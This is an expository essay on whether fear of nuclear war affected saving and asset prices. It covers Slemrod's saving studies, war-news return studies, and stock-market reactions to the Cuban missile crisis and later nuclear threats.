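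Nobody sells exactly this contract, but options on share indices come close because they can pay out after a large market fall. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin used option prices to estimate how large a disaster investors had in mind. Ghosh and Julliard report that the implied disasters were much smaller than those in the usual rare-disaster models.

A defender can reply that an option is worth something only if somebody pays out on it. After a collapse, the seller may be bankrupt, or the exchange may have closed, as every major exchange did in 1914. If buyers expect to be paid in only one collapse out of five, the contract above is worth less than 2 cents, and a low price is weak evidence of how likely they think a collapse is.

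This reply works best for disasters on the scale of a world war, which account for most of the premium in Barro's model. But many of those disasters also ruined the holders of government debt, in which case investors have no reason to demand a higher return on shares than on bills. The reply therefore depends on disasters in which option sellers fail but governments still pay their debts in sound money. Such disasters do happen, as when Britain kept paying interest on consols while the London exchange was shut, but it is doubtful that they are frequent and large enough to justify several percentage points of extra return every year. The reply does not apply to milder crashes, in which exchanges stay open and option sellers pay. For those, option prices are good evidence of what investors fear.

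The main number in the theory, the yearly chance of disaster, is hard to check. Most of Barro's 60 contractions belong to three events, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Three events in a century are compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance anywhere between 0.6% and 8.8%. Share returns don't determine the chance either, because the figure they imply depends on how severe disasters are. To produce a premium of 7 points with γ at 4, Barro's model needs a yearly chance of 2.2% with the historical mix of disasters, 1% if every disaster halves output, and 13.9% if every disaster destroys a quarter of it.

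Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan compare parameters like the chance of disaster to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see and infer from its effects. If an economist estimates that chance from share prices, the estimate is not independent evidence that investors have priced the danger correctly.

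## Did fear of nuclear war affect saving and asset prices over the Cold War?

Barro's method of counting past disasters can't estimate the chance of a nuclear war between great powers, because there has never been one. But during the Cold War pollsters asked people how likely they thought a world war was, which gives a measure of fear that doesn't depend on share prices. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod began to compare such measures with how much people saved. He found that saving was lower among people who were more afraid and in countries where fear was greater, though some of his estimates are too large to be credible. Share prices mostly reacted mildly and briefly to war scares.

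### Saving for a future that may not come

Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, started from the idea that people save less if they doubt that they or their heirs will live to spend the money. Imagine a woman whose lifetime earnings are worth $1 million today, of which she earns $800,000 in the next thirty years. There is a chance p that a nuclear war then kills her. In a simple version of Slemrod's model, which counts later spending as worth three quarters of present spending, she will spend

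$1 million / [1 + 0.75 × (1 − p)]

over those thirty years. With no risk of war, that is $571,000, so she saves 29% of what she earns. With a 10% risk, which is about 0.35% a year, she spends $597,000 and saves 25%. People who are less willing to shift spending from one period to another would react less. Depending on that willingness, Slemrod calculated that a 10% risk lowers saving by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points.

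In Barro's model, fear of disaster makes people save more because they expect to survive it with less money, whereas in Slemrod's model they expect to die. Americans in the Cold War seem to have been closer to Slemrod's case, since 89% of those Gallup polled in 1963 put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or worse.

A nuclear war would also destroy factories, so firms that expect one should build fewer of them. Lower saving pushes real interest rates up, while lower investment pushes them down. So even if Slemrod is right about saving, nuclear fear could have moved bond prices in either direction.

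### The Doomsday Clock

Pollsters had not asked Americans the same question about war over a long enough period, so Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has printed since 1947. The Bulletin's editors move the hands closer to midnight when they think the danger of nuclear war has grown. Between 1948 and 1979 the setting ranged from two to twelve minutes before midnight. Slemrod compared the setting with net private saving, the share of their income that households and companies put aside, and allowed for changes in income, wealth and unemployment.

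Moving the Clock from twelve minutes before midnight to two was associated with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate, which averaged 10.2%. Slemrod also multiplied the Clock's reading by the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, because a war would have killed far more people in 1979 than in 1950. This measure fitted the data better and gave a larger effect. At the 1979 level of Soviet weaponry, moving the Clock five minutes closer to midnight was associated with a fall in the saving rate of 3.9 points.

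The larger estimate is less convincing because the Soviet arsenal grew enormously over those decades, and anything else that changed steadily, such as pensions or access to credit, could produce a similar result. Slemrod needed the weapons to explain why Americans saved no more in the 1970s, when the Clock stood much further from midnight, than in the 1950s.

The editors moved the Clock only eight times in the 32 years, so Slemrod had far fewer independent observations than years of data. The errors in the equations that used the Clock without the weapons also came in long runs of the same sign, which makes estimates look more precise than they are. When he corrected for this, the size of the effect hardly changed, but one of the estimates was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

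Slemrod argued that a measure as crude as the Doomsday Clock probably understates the true effect. This holds if the Clock's errors are random, but they may not be. The setting reflects the opinion of a few editors, and it stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added a measure of press coverage and again found a large effect, though Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive.

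As the Cold War came to an end, the editors moved the Clock from three minutes to midnight in 1984 to seventeen in 1991. By Slemrod's smaller estimate, this should have raised the saving rate by more than 2 percentage points. Instead, American households saved less and less during the 1990s. Rising share prices and easier credit may have outweighed the relief from nuclear fear, but if so, that relief cannot have mattered much to saving.

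### Twenty countries and a telephone survey

Comparing countries at the same time avoids the problem of trends. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) used a Gallup poll that asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years from 0 to 10. Slemrod measured fear as the share of people with an opinion who put the chance at 50% or more, and compared it with average saving rates from 1981 to 1984 in twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

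In countries where the share of people expecting war was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was 2.5 points lower. The difference rose to 4.1 points after Slemrod controlled for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and the share of older men still working. It was about the same without the United States, where people were unusually fearful and the saving rate was low.

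These estimates give large countries more weight. When Slemrod weighted all twenty equally, the estimated effect of 10 points more fear shrank to 2.2 points less saving, with a margin of error from about 6 points less to 2 points more. Countries also differ in many ways that his equation leaves out, such as how easily households can borrow, and twenty observations are too few to control for them all.

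The main estimate is also hard to believe because it is so large. It implies that the national saving rate falls by 4.1 points when the share of people who expect a war rises by 10 points. If only those additional people changed their behaviour, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Other people presumably became somewhat more worried too, which makes the estimate less implausible, but it is still far above what Slemrod's own model suggests for a moderate increase in risk.

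American opinion soon changed enough to test this estimate. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that the share of Americans who put the chance of world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If a 10-point drop in this share raises the saving rate by 4.1 points, the 23-point drop should have raised the American rate by 9.4 points, roughly doubling it, but the rate fell.

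Other researchers had mixed results. Slemrod reports that Patric Hendershott and Joseph Peek, using several definitions of saving, also found that fear of nuclear war lowered American saving after World War II. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent relationship in national figures for several rich countries. But in a survey of individual Americans, they found that those who feared nuclear war saved less, at least among people who saved anything.

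Russett and Slemrod followed this up with telephone surveys in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving rather than running down their savings. Changes in their saving and their plans to save showed the same pattern. These results held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is the best evidence for Slemrod's idea, because all the respondents lived in the same country in the same year, so neither trends nor national differences can explain the results. But an unmeasured trait such as fatalism could lead people both to expect a war and to neglect saving for retirement. Nuclear fear probably reduced saving somewhat, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much.

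### Korea and the fear of inflation

North Korea invaded the South on Sunday 25 June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test. The next day the S&P index of American shares fell 5.4%, more than on the first trading day after Pearl Harbor, but the fall was short-lived. Ferguson finds that later events that made a world war more likely, such as China's entry into the fighting that autumn, barely affected prices, even though General Douglas MacArthur was pressing for permission to use atomic weapons.

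The larger moves were upwards. Investors in London bought shares in Rhodesian copper mines, and within three weeks The Economist described a far-reaching boom in commodity prices. Rubber, tin, lead and cotton were also in demand, because investors expected the United States to rearm while consumers were already buying heavily. At their wartime peaks, most of the commodities Ferguson tracks were up between 14% (wheat) and 79% (sugar).

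Ferguson attributes this to what investors had learned from the Second World War. Prices had fallen back in the early 1920s but not after 1945, so another big war seemed likely to raise the cost of living permanently. Shares and commodities offered some protection against inflation, while bonds offered none. The Dow Jones index gained almost 60% during the Korean War, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *Geopolitics vs. Markets*.

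Firstlinks' *What happened in the last Korean War?* describes how Australian shares surged early in the war and then fell 36% between May 1951 and September 1952, while the American market stayed strong. Australia depended largely on wool exports, and the price of wool had soared during the commodity boom and then collapsed. The rise and the fall had more to do with rearmament than with the danger of nuclear war.

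The 5.4% fall in American shares was a reasonable reaction to the risk that a distant invasion would escalate. If investors thought a third world war would halve the value of those shares, the fall means they raised their estimate of its probability by at most 11 percentage points, and by less if some of the fall came from higher taxes or the war in Korea itself. The Soviet Union had no more than five operational atomic bombs, against 369 American ones, so a world war in 1950 would have devastated Europe while leaving most American companies in business. German shares did not catch up until long after the threat had receded, though Germany was also recovering from the previous war. The small fall in New York is therefore weak evidence of how investors would price a war that destroyed the United States.

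### What the price of lithium shares gave away

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to identify a secret ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, but his colleagues would not tell him what the ingredients were. He looked up which companies produced the materials that people were speculating about and compared their share prices. Shares in one small lithium producer had soared, so he guessed lithium, and he was right. RAND withdrew the memo he wrote about it.

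In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, used share prices to infer that lithium was the fuel in the hydrogen bomb. Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise with historical prices in 2014. He found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 28% in March 1954, the month of the Castle Bravo bomb test, and 461% over the year.

This example shows how prices combine information held by many different people. None of the buyers had to know what the lithium was for. Someone who noticed that the company was getting unusually large orders had a reason to buy, and each purchase pushed up the price a little more, until an economist could draw the right conclusion from the share prices in a newspaper. But some people already knew the secret, and buyers could profit from it within months. Nobody knew the probability of nuclear war, and it is much less clear how anyone could have made money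 from estimating it correctly. The lithium case is also a single success, and people have had little reason to retell the cases in which share prices pointed to the wrong metal.

### War news and share returns

Studies of many events better show how much war affects share prices. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) examines 49 major political, military and policy events from 1941 to 1987. It includes only events that led the front page of The New York Times and that its business section said had affected investors, which should favour large reactions. The S&P index moved by an average of 1.46%, up or down, on these days, against 0.56% on all days.

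Several alarming events hardly moved the index. It changed by less than 0.3% after the news of Hiroshima, after the United States admitted in 1960 that a U-2 aircraft shot down over the Soviet Union had been spying, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Shares fell by 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, more than they fell after the outbreak of the Korean War.

Cutler and colleagues also listed the fifty largest daily moves in share prices since 1946 and looked up how The New York Times explained them. Only four had to do with confrontation with the communist powers. Two were falls at the start of the Korean War, one was a fall during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 (when investors were also worried about price controls), and one was a rise during the Cuban missile crisis. Many of the others had no important news behind them. If fear of nuclear war had a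 large effect on share prices, the effect did not come through sudden moves.

A slowly changing fear could still affect returns through the risk premium. Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee (2011), in *Time-varying rare disaster risk and stock returns*, tested this with 447 international political crises between 1918 and 2006. Changes in their crisis index had a large effect on the level and volatility of world share returns. Shares also tended to be cheaper relative to earnings and dividends when the index was high, as one would expect if investors were pricing in the danger.

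A measure based on newspaper articles changes more often. The economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built a geopolitical risk index by counting articles that mention wars, terrorism and international tension. The index jumps at the start of the Korean War and during the Cuban missile crisis, and investment and share prices tend to be lower after high readings.

In *War Discourse and Disaster Premia*, Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong (2023) analysed seven million New York Times articles from 160 years. They gave a computer program a few starting words for each of 14 topics. For war, these were "conflict", "tension", "terrorism", "terrorist" and "war". The program found other words that tended to appear alongside them and estimated how much of each article dealt with each topic. They repeated this for every month using only the previous ten years of articles, so the estimates did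 not rely on hindsight and could adjust as words changed meaning.

Coverage of war predicted share returns better than coverage of any other topic. Between 1871 and 2019, when coverage of war was one standard deviation higher (a typical swing), American shares outperformed safe lending by about 0.3 percentage points more in the following month, or 3.8 points at an annual rate. Over the last twenty years of the data, the annual figure was 9.8 points. Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated the test with words that should be unrelated to returns, to check that their result didn't come from a lucky choice of words. Over the full period, the chance of matching the war topic by luck was about 0.5%.

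The effect is real but small, since the war topic accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in monthly share returns over the full period. This may be why Dimson and colleagues found no link between an index of geopolitical threats and later returns on world shares. Hirshleifer and colleagues also report that their measure predicts returns better than Caldara and Iacoviello's word-counting method.

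Higher returns after war news could be fair compensation for a real danger, or investors may be overreacting to frightening headlines and selling too cheaply. Hirshleifer and colleagues could not decide between these explanations. *War Discourse and the Cross Section of Expected Stock Returns* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2023) leaves a similar question open. It finds that shares that do well when war seems more likely earn lower returns on average, either because they are useful insurance or because investors pay too much for them.

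None of these studies separates the risk of nuclear war from that of other conflicts, so nobody can say exactly how much of these effects it explains, but the timing suggests that its share is small. The war topic predicted returns from 1871 to 1949, almost all of it before nuclear weapons existed, and did so most strongly in the first two decades of this century, when newspapers covered terrorism heavily. The topic's starting words do not include "nuclear". The crises studied by Berkman and colleagues go back to 1918, and the large premium on American shares is older still. Investors in the 1950s may well have demanded some extra return for the risk of a nuclear war that never happened (a peso problem), but these data cannot show whether they did.

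### Threats since 2022

Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine show how hard it is to measure the effect of nuclear fear, even with daily prices. Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert on Sunday 27 February 2022, and the S&P 500 fell 0.2% the next day. On 21 September he said that his threat to use every available weapon was no bluff. The index fell 1.7% that day, but the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates by three quarters of a point. On the evening of 6 October Joe Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since 1962. Shares fell 2.8% the next day, but a strong employment report that day also made further rate rises more likely.

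The February reaction is the least likely to reflect interest-rate news, but it may partly reflect the severe sanctions that Western governments had announced that weekend. If a nuclear war would destroy 80% of the value of American shares, as in the North Korean example, a 0.2% fall would correspond to a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in the probability of war. However, shares often fall by that much.

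When missile strikes began in the Middle East on 13 June 2025, S&P 500 futures fell 1.6% and soon recovered, according to The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown*. The Iran war affected more markets in March 2026. A Wealth of Common Sense describes a day when shares, bonds, gold and bitcoin all fell, while oil and the dollar rose. Slemrod's theory predicts that bond prices fall when people doubt their future and save less, but oil was also getting more expensive, so expected inflation is a simpler explanation. As in 1950, investors seem to have worried mostly about the war's effect on prices and borrowing costs.

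South Korea has lived with the threat of a ruinous war for decades, and its shares have long been cheap by international standards. The Economist cites Sohyun Kang of the Korea Capital Markets Institute, who blames poor corporate governance rather than North Korea. It adds that South Koreans can hardly protect themselves against such a war and that many prefer to ignore it. But foreign shareholders would survive a war confined to Korea, so they should want compensation for the risk. If they see a 1% chance each year of losing everything, they will want about 1 percentage point more in yearly returns. With dividend growth unchanged, that lowers the price of a share that would otherwise sell at 20 times its dividend by about a sixth. Investors cannot tell from the price alone whether a discount of that size comes from war risk or bad governance, since either could cause it.

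## What did markets do during the Cuban missile crisis?

For most of the Cold War the fear of nuclear war changed slowly, so its effect on share prices is hard to separate from other influences. In October 1962 the danger rose on a single evening and had mostly faded within a week. American shares fell 2.63% on the first trading day after President Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, which seems a very small fall for what may have been the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The share prices of individual companies suggest that investors took the danger of attack into account. It is harder to say whether they did so enough, because that depends on how likely they thought war was.

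### Thirty days of prices

The American government discovered the missile sites on 14 and 15 October and kept them secret for a week. On Monday 22 October rumours reached Wall Street, where shares fell and then partly recovered. At seven that evening Kennedy went on television to announce a naval quarantine of Cuba and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. Most of the dates and prices below come from Finer's doctoral dissertation, *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (2021), and the gold price comes from *Time* magazine.

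| Date | News | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Rumours about Cuba; Kennedy's address in the evening | New York shares fall early, then rally |
| 23 October | First trading day after the address | American shares −2.63%; four-week Treasury yield −0.005 points; gold in London at $35.175 |
| 24 October | Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, writes to Bertrand Russell that he will not act rashly | Shares rebound in the last minutes of trading |
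| 28 October (Sunday) | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles | On the 29th, war industries lose their lead over consumer industries |
| 8 November | The Pentagon presents photographs of the missiles' removal | On the 9th, companies based in big cities regain much of their lost ground |
| 20 November | Kennedy lifts the quarantine | Large companies based in big cities have broadly caught up |

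Gold reached its highest price of 1962, as speculators in Europe and Asia exchanged their currencies for bullion. But that was only 0.5% above the official American price of $35 an ounce. Central banks were working together to hold the London price near that level, so even widespread fear could not have raised the price much. The prices of other commodities were freer to move, and speculators who expected shortages pushed up sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton.

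Treasury yields barely changed, and trading was light. The New York Times reported on 24 October that the quick sale of a new issue by American Telephone had encouraged bond investors.

*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) ranks the S&P 500's fall on 23 October as its fourth-largest daily fall between 1960 and 1965, just behind the one on the day of Kennedy's assassination. Shares had fallen much further, by 6.95%, on 28 May that year, for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

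The prices that show how much investors feared the crisis are those from the days when nobody knew how it would end. Burdekin and Siklos quote Dan McCrum of the Financial Times, who says share prices fell about 7% and had mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev gave way. *The Cuban missile crisis never happened*, a 2014 blog post by The Market Monetarist, argues that investors hardly cared, because the S&P 500 was flat over the thirteen days of the stand-off. But even investors who were terrified on 23 October had good reason to buy again once the danger passed, so comparing only the start and end of the crisis can hide their fear.

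### Companies in the likely targets

Investors clearly thought about what the crisis would do to the economy. On 23 October, shares in toy makers fell 8.8% and those in construction companies 6.1%, while steel shares rose 1.4% and aircraft makers' shares 0.6%. Kennedy had warned of a long period of sacrifice, and the shares that rose were in industries that would supply a war effort. But this pattern fits a conventional war or a long arms build-up better than a nuclear exchange, which would leave little demand for steel.

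Finer therefore looked for a difference that a nuclear attack would cause but rearmament would not. Americans polled by Gallup in 1951 expected the Soviet Union to strike the largest and most important cities first, especially New York. Government experts predicted much the same in secret war games, but also expected strikes on military bases. Finer located the headquarters of 601 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, mostly using their annual reports for 1962. Of these, 387 were in the ten most populous urban areas, including 207 in and around New York, and 214 were elsewhere.

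The location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to what it would lose, since its factories and customers may be hundreds of miles away. Using headquarters should therefore make the two groups more alike and any difference between them harder to find.

Big-city companies might also have done badly simply because more of them were in industries that a war economy would hurt. To allow for this, Finer estimated

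return on 23 October = industry effect + G × D + effects of three share characteristics + noise,

where D is 1 for a company in one of the ten areas and 0 for any other, so G is the extra return on big-city companies. With the industry effect in the equation, a New York toy maker's shares count as weak only if they did worse than those of toy makers elsewhere. The three characteristics are how strongly a share usually moves with the whole market, with the shares of small companies, and with shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value. Finer dropped industries with only one company, which left 568 companies.

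| Companies compared | Extra fall in big cities | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All, without controls | 0.78% | 3.62 |
| All, with controls | 0.73% | 3.87 |
| Larger half, with controls | 0.99% | 4.49 |
| Smaller half, with controls | 0.30% | 0.68 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so the 95% range around the main estimate is about 0.4% to 1.1%. Finer also predicted each company's return from how companies' stocks had moved together over the previous eighteen months, and got nearly the same answer.

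He also ran two placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where there should be no effect. In one, he randomly reassigned the companies to big cities or elsewhere 1,000 times. With the controls, none of the random groupings produced a difference as large as the real one. In the other, he kept the real groups and repeated the calculation for each of 1,000 trading days between October 1960 and October 1964. The difference on 23 October was the largest, and its t-statistic was the second largest.

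The usual formula implies that luck would produce a t-statistic as large as 3.87 on only about one day in 10,000. But another of these 1,000 days had a t-statistic of 4.48, so the formula probably overstates how certain the result is. Big-city companies also tended to do worse whenever the market fell, which may account for part of the difference. Still, 23 October ranks first or second out of 1,000 days, which is strong evidence, and it stands out even among days when the market fell.

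Nearness to Cuba seems to have mattered as well. Companies based in Florida lost an extra 3.2% and those in Texas 1.9%, though there were only six in Florida and fifteen in Texas. Burdekin and Siklos cite a study by Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang that found more births in states near Cuba nine months later, which may mean that people there felt their lives were in danger. The increase in Florida was tiny, less than 0.2 births per thousand women. Companies in states with important military bases, which the government's experts expected the Soviet Union to hit hard, had no extra losses. This may be chance, since there were only ten of them, or investors may not have thought about missile silos.

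### Did the difference disappear with the danger?

If investors sold shares in big-city companies because they feared an attack, those share prices should have recovered as the crisis eased. Among large companies, they did recover, and they had broadly caught up with the rest by the time Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

The timing of the gap is harder to explain. It shrank on 24 October, when news of Khrushchev's letter to Russell reached the market, but then widened again and lasted until 8 November, well after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. It narrowed sharply on 9 November, the first trading day after the Pentagon presented its photographs. Investors may not have trusted Khrushchev until they saw proof, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had warned on 28 October that it was too early to call the crisis over. But the gap between war industries and consumer industries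 had already closed on 29 October, and it is odd that investors would stop worrying about a war economy eleven days before they stopped worrying about nuclear attack.

By contrast, shares of small companies in big cities gradually fell behind by more than 1% and had not caught up when the crisis ended. Finer suggests that investors already knew where the large companies were and had to find out where the small ones were. But these shares may have started falling behind before Kennedy spoke, so this explanation is only a guess.

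The gap gives a rough idea of how much more likely investors thought war had become. If a nuclear war would destroy 90% of the value of big-city companies and 60% of the value of the others, a difference of 30 percentage points, then a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of war would produce the gap of 0.73%, because 2.4% × 30% is about 0.7%. It would also lower the whole market by about 2%, which is most of the actual fall.

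If the two groups would lose 80% and 70% of their value in a nuclear war, investors' estimate of the chance of war would have to rise by 7 percentage points to produce the same gap. That would have lowered the market by more than 5%, about twice as much as it fell. So if fear of nuclear war caused both the gap and the fall, investors must have expected a company's location to matter a good deal, and their estimate of the chance of war probably rose by only a few points.

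### How likely did Americans think nuclear war was?

During tense periods of the 1950s and early 1960s, almost half of the Americans polled by Gallup thought a world war was likely within five years. Among college graduates and people with high incomes, who were more likely to own shares, the figure was about a third. Roughly two thirds of graduates expected such a war to become nuclear.

Few Americans were confident of surviving a nuclear war, but a majority in a December 1963 survey believed the country could recover from one. On that view, shares in American companies might still be worth something afterwards, so investors had a reason to care which companies would survive.

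Gallup asked people whether they thought a war was likely, not how probable they thought it was, so Finer made several assumptions to convert the answers into a probability. He used graduates' answers as a guide to what investors believed. After he adjusted for wars that would stay conventional, about 9% of graduates thought nuclear war likely within five years in calm periods, and 19% did in tense ones. He took "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%. Since a third of graduates in the 1963 survey had put the chance at or near zero, he assumed that a third always did. He then fitted a smooth curve to the rest, so that the share of graduates above 50% matched the share who thought nuclear war likely. On these assumptions, the median graduate saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years in calm periods and a 25% chance in tense ones.

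Finer's model assumes that nuclear war can begin only during a crisis. Between July 1953 and July 1965 there were seven crises with at least a subtle nuclear threat: two over the Taiwan Straits, two over Berlin, and one each over Suez, Lebanon and Cuba. They lasted 0.30 years on average. To reproduce the survey beliefs, war has to break out at a rate of 0.30 a year while a crisis lasts, so the chance that a typical crisis ends in nuclear war is about

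0.30 × 0.30 = 9%.

If the true risk was 9% in each crisis, there was about a 52% chance that all seven would end peacefully, so the fact that they did doesn't suggest that graduates were too pessimistic.

A better reason to doubt the figure is that no survey respondent gave it. It comes from the curve, and a curve with a different shape could have produced a noticeably higher or lower number. It is also an average over seven crises, and newspaper reports suggest that investors considered Cuba more serious than the earlier ones. Polls cited by Burdekin and Siklos seem to point the other way, but only weakly. In them, 59% of Americans called Cuba a threat to world peace, while the perceived danger of war was only 5% by February 1963, months after the crisis had ended.

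### How far should shares have fallen?

Suppose that a nuclear war would destroy between 50% and 90% of the value of American shares. If Kennedy's address raised its probability from zero to 9%, shares should have fallen by between

9% × 50% = 4.5% and 9% × 90% = 8.1%.

They fell by 2.63%, so investors seem to have reacted only a third to three fifths as strongly as their beliefs required.

But the probability was already above zero before the address. The Soviet Union and Cuba announced an arms agreement on 3 September, and six days later The New York Times wrote of a new Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union warned on Friday 21 September that war was possible. The S&P 500 fell 1.8% the following Monday, though there is no evidence that the warning caused the fall.

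Finer's estimates suggest how much of the loss investors might already have expected. In his model, a tense period turns into a crisis 78% of the time and otherwise calms down. An investor who knew this in September would already have taken 78% of the expected loss into account, so the address would add only the remaining 22%, a fall of 1.0% to 1.8%. Shares actually fell by more than that. In the full model, shares fall by about 4.6% when a calm period becomes tense, well before any crisis, and by less when one begins. An event study of 23 October would miss the earlier, larger fall.

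Neither calculation allows for investors' dislike of risk, which rare-disaster models measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 4, a disaster that halves consumption counts 16 times as much, so even the 1.0% fall becomes 16%.

Finer therefore looked for the value of γ that would make his model match the actual fall in shares and the tiny change in Treasury yields, as well as typical share prices and interest rates of the period. That value depends on how much survivors would lose.

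| Fall in survivors' consumption | γ that fits the prices | Share of Treasury bills' value that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 65% |
| 75% | 1.62 | 34% |
| 90% | 1.41 | 14% |

The best case, a 50% fall, comes from a 1958 war game in which government experts predicted that labour productivity might recover to half its pre-war level within a year. The last column helps to explain why Treasury yields hardly moved, since investors had little reason to rush into government debt if they thought a war would ruin that too.

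Barro gives 2 to 5 as the usual range for γ, and other rare-disaster models use values from 3 to 6. If Cuba was more dangerous than a typical crisis, the values of γ that fit would be even lower than those in the table. On these figures, investors in 1962 feared nuclear war less than the models require them to fear depressions and ordinary wars.

Finer leaves open three explanations: investors may have underreacted, they may have minded risk less than economists usually assume, or the surveys may poorly reflect what the people who set prices believed.

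If investors generally minded risk so little, the rare-disaster models could not explain why shares have returned so much more than safe debt. It is more likely that the surveys are misleading. A third of graduates saw almost no chance of nuclear war. If they were buying from frightened sellers, prices would have reflected their opinion more than the average graduate's.

Professional fund managers may also have acted less cautiously than they felt. A manager who sold shares would gain little from protecting other people's money if war came, even if he survived, and otherwise his returns would be lower than his rivals' and his career might suffer. Small investors had been trading much less in 1962, so the managers' choices probably had an unusually large influence on prices. But if this is why shares fell so little, prices did underreact to what people believed, because of how managers were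 paid and judged.

### Toronto and Mexico City

A nuclear war would have been a disaster for Canada and Mexico too. John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, said on the evening of Kennedy's address that the missiles threatened his country's major cities. Burdekin and Siklos collected daily share prices for both countries from old newspapers and compared them with the S&P 500.

Toronto's index fell 1.8% on 23 October, its twelfth-largest daily fall between 1960 and 1965. Mexican shares rose that day, and none of the thirteen days of the crisis was among the twenty worst for the Mexican market.

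Statistical tests do not give a clear answer either. A test for structural breaks in American returns finds one on 23 October when it uses only 1962 data. With data up to 1965, the only break it finds is in June 1962. When Burdekin and Siklos treat 16 to 28 October as a single period, returns in all three countries look normal. After they allow for the tendency of turbulent days to cluster, American returns are 0.38 percentage points a day lower than usual, or about 3.4% over the nine trading days. Four of those days came before 22 October, when investors did not yet know about the missiles, so this method probably understates the effect of the news.

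Burdekin and Siklos put more weight on a test of the worst days. They measure uncertainty by how extreme American share returns had been over three days. When uncertainty was one unit higher, the worst 1% of returns were lower by 1.1 percentage points in the United States and Mexico and by 1.3 points in Canada. The worst 10% of returns were lower by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Burdekin and Siklos conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging to share prices. The evidence is weak, because the test covers four years and provides little information about October 1962. Only about half a dozen days make up the worst 1% in the American data, and four of the six largest falls from 1962 to 1965 came in May and June 1962. Burdekin and Siklos also calculate uncertainty from American share returns, so very bad days on Wall Street would be expected to coincide with high readings.

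Their data on 38 American companies are easier to interpret. On 23 October, the share prices of 31 were stable or fell. The exceptions included several oil and steel companies, which fits Finer's finding that investors were preparing for a war economy.

### Why was the fall so small?

According to Finer, Ferguson suggested that investors either could not assess the economic effects of nuclear war or saw no point in acting on the risk. Burdekin and Siklos similarly argue that someone who bet on a market collapse could win only if there was a nuclear war, which he probably would not survive.

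This may have kept some people from selling, but most investors cannot have thought this way. They marked down companies in New York and Chicago more than those elsewhere, which they would have had no reason to do if they had all seen no point in preparing for nuclear war. Most Americans also expected the country to survive, so a careful investor could hope to benefit from selling the right shares.

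Investors may have thought war unlikely. The Economist headed one of its reports that October "Well short of panic". But The New York Times wrote in November that "frenzied investors created a near-panic" before prices recovered. The Market Monetarist suggests that investors were calm because both governments knew that nobody could win a nuclear war, so neither had an incentive to start one. But a war can begin by accident or miscalculation even if neither side wants it. Kennedy worried about this after an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis.

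The same blog post says the market was right, because there was no war. The lack of a war is weak evidence, since peace was by far the most likely outcome even if the chance of war was 9%.

Share prices probably already reflected some of the danger. The Market Monetarist, a blog, notes that shares had fallen more than 20% in the months before the crisis. But the worst of the fall came in May and June, before the first missiles reached Cuba in September, and the blog mostly attributes it to a slowdown in spending caused by tight money. Shares rose strongly in all three countries after the crisis, possibly because a long-standing fear had eased, though the American economy was also recovering.

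A more convincing argument is that investors had lived with the threat of nuclear war for years. The Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1949, and the superpowers had confronted each other over Berlin in 1961. Kennedy's address would have been bad news, but not a complete surprise, to anyone who already expected such a crisis sooner or later.

Underreaction is the hardest explanation to test, because doing so requires knowing what the people who set prices believed. Some support for it comes from the Second World War. Burdekin and Siklos cite research by Jedrzej Bialkowski and Ehud Ronn on France and Poland, whose share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks even though both countries were about to lose their independence. With γ at a normal value and a 9% chance of war, investors in 1962 underreacted badly, but they may not have underreacted at all if they thought the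 chance was 1% or 2%. A mixture of moderate fear and earlier anticipation explains the prices at least as well as blindness to the danger does.

### What investors could not have known

Even investors who made good use of the newspapers could not have known how dangerous the crisis was, because the American government did not know either. It thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 43,000. It also did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons, some about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which they might have used against an American invasion. Kennedy was seriously considering an invasion. On 26 October he told his advisers that he doubted diplomacy would succeed, and that the alternative was an air strike and probably an invasion.

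A few private citizens knew more than investors did. On 24 October, Khrushchev told William Knox, an American Westinghouse executive in Moscow, that there were nuclear warheads in Cuba. Knox reported this to the State Department, which then had no sightings of warheads to confirm it.

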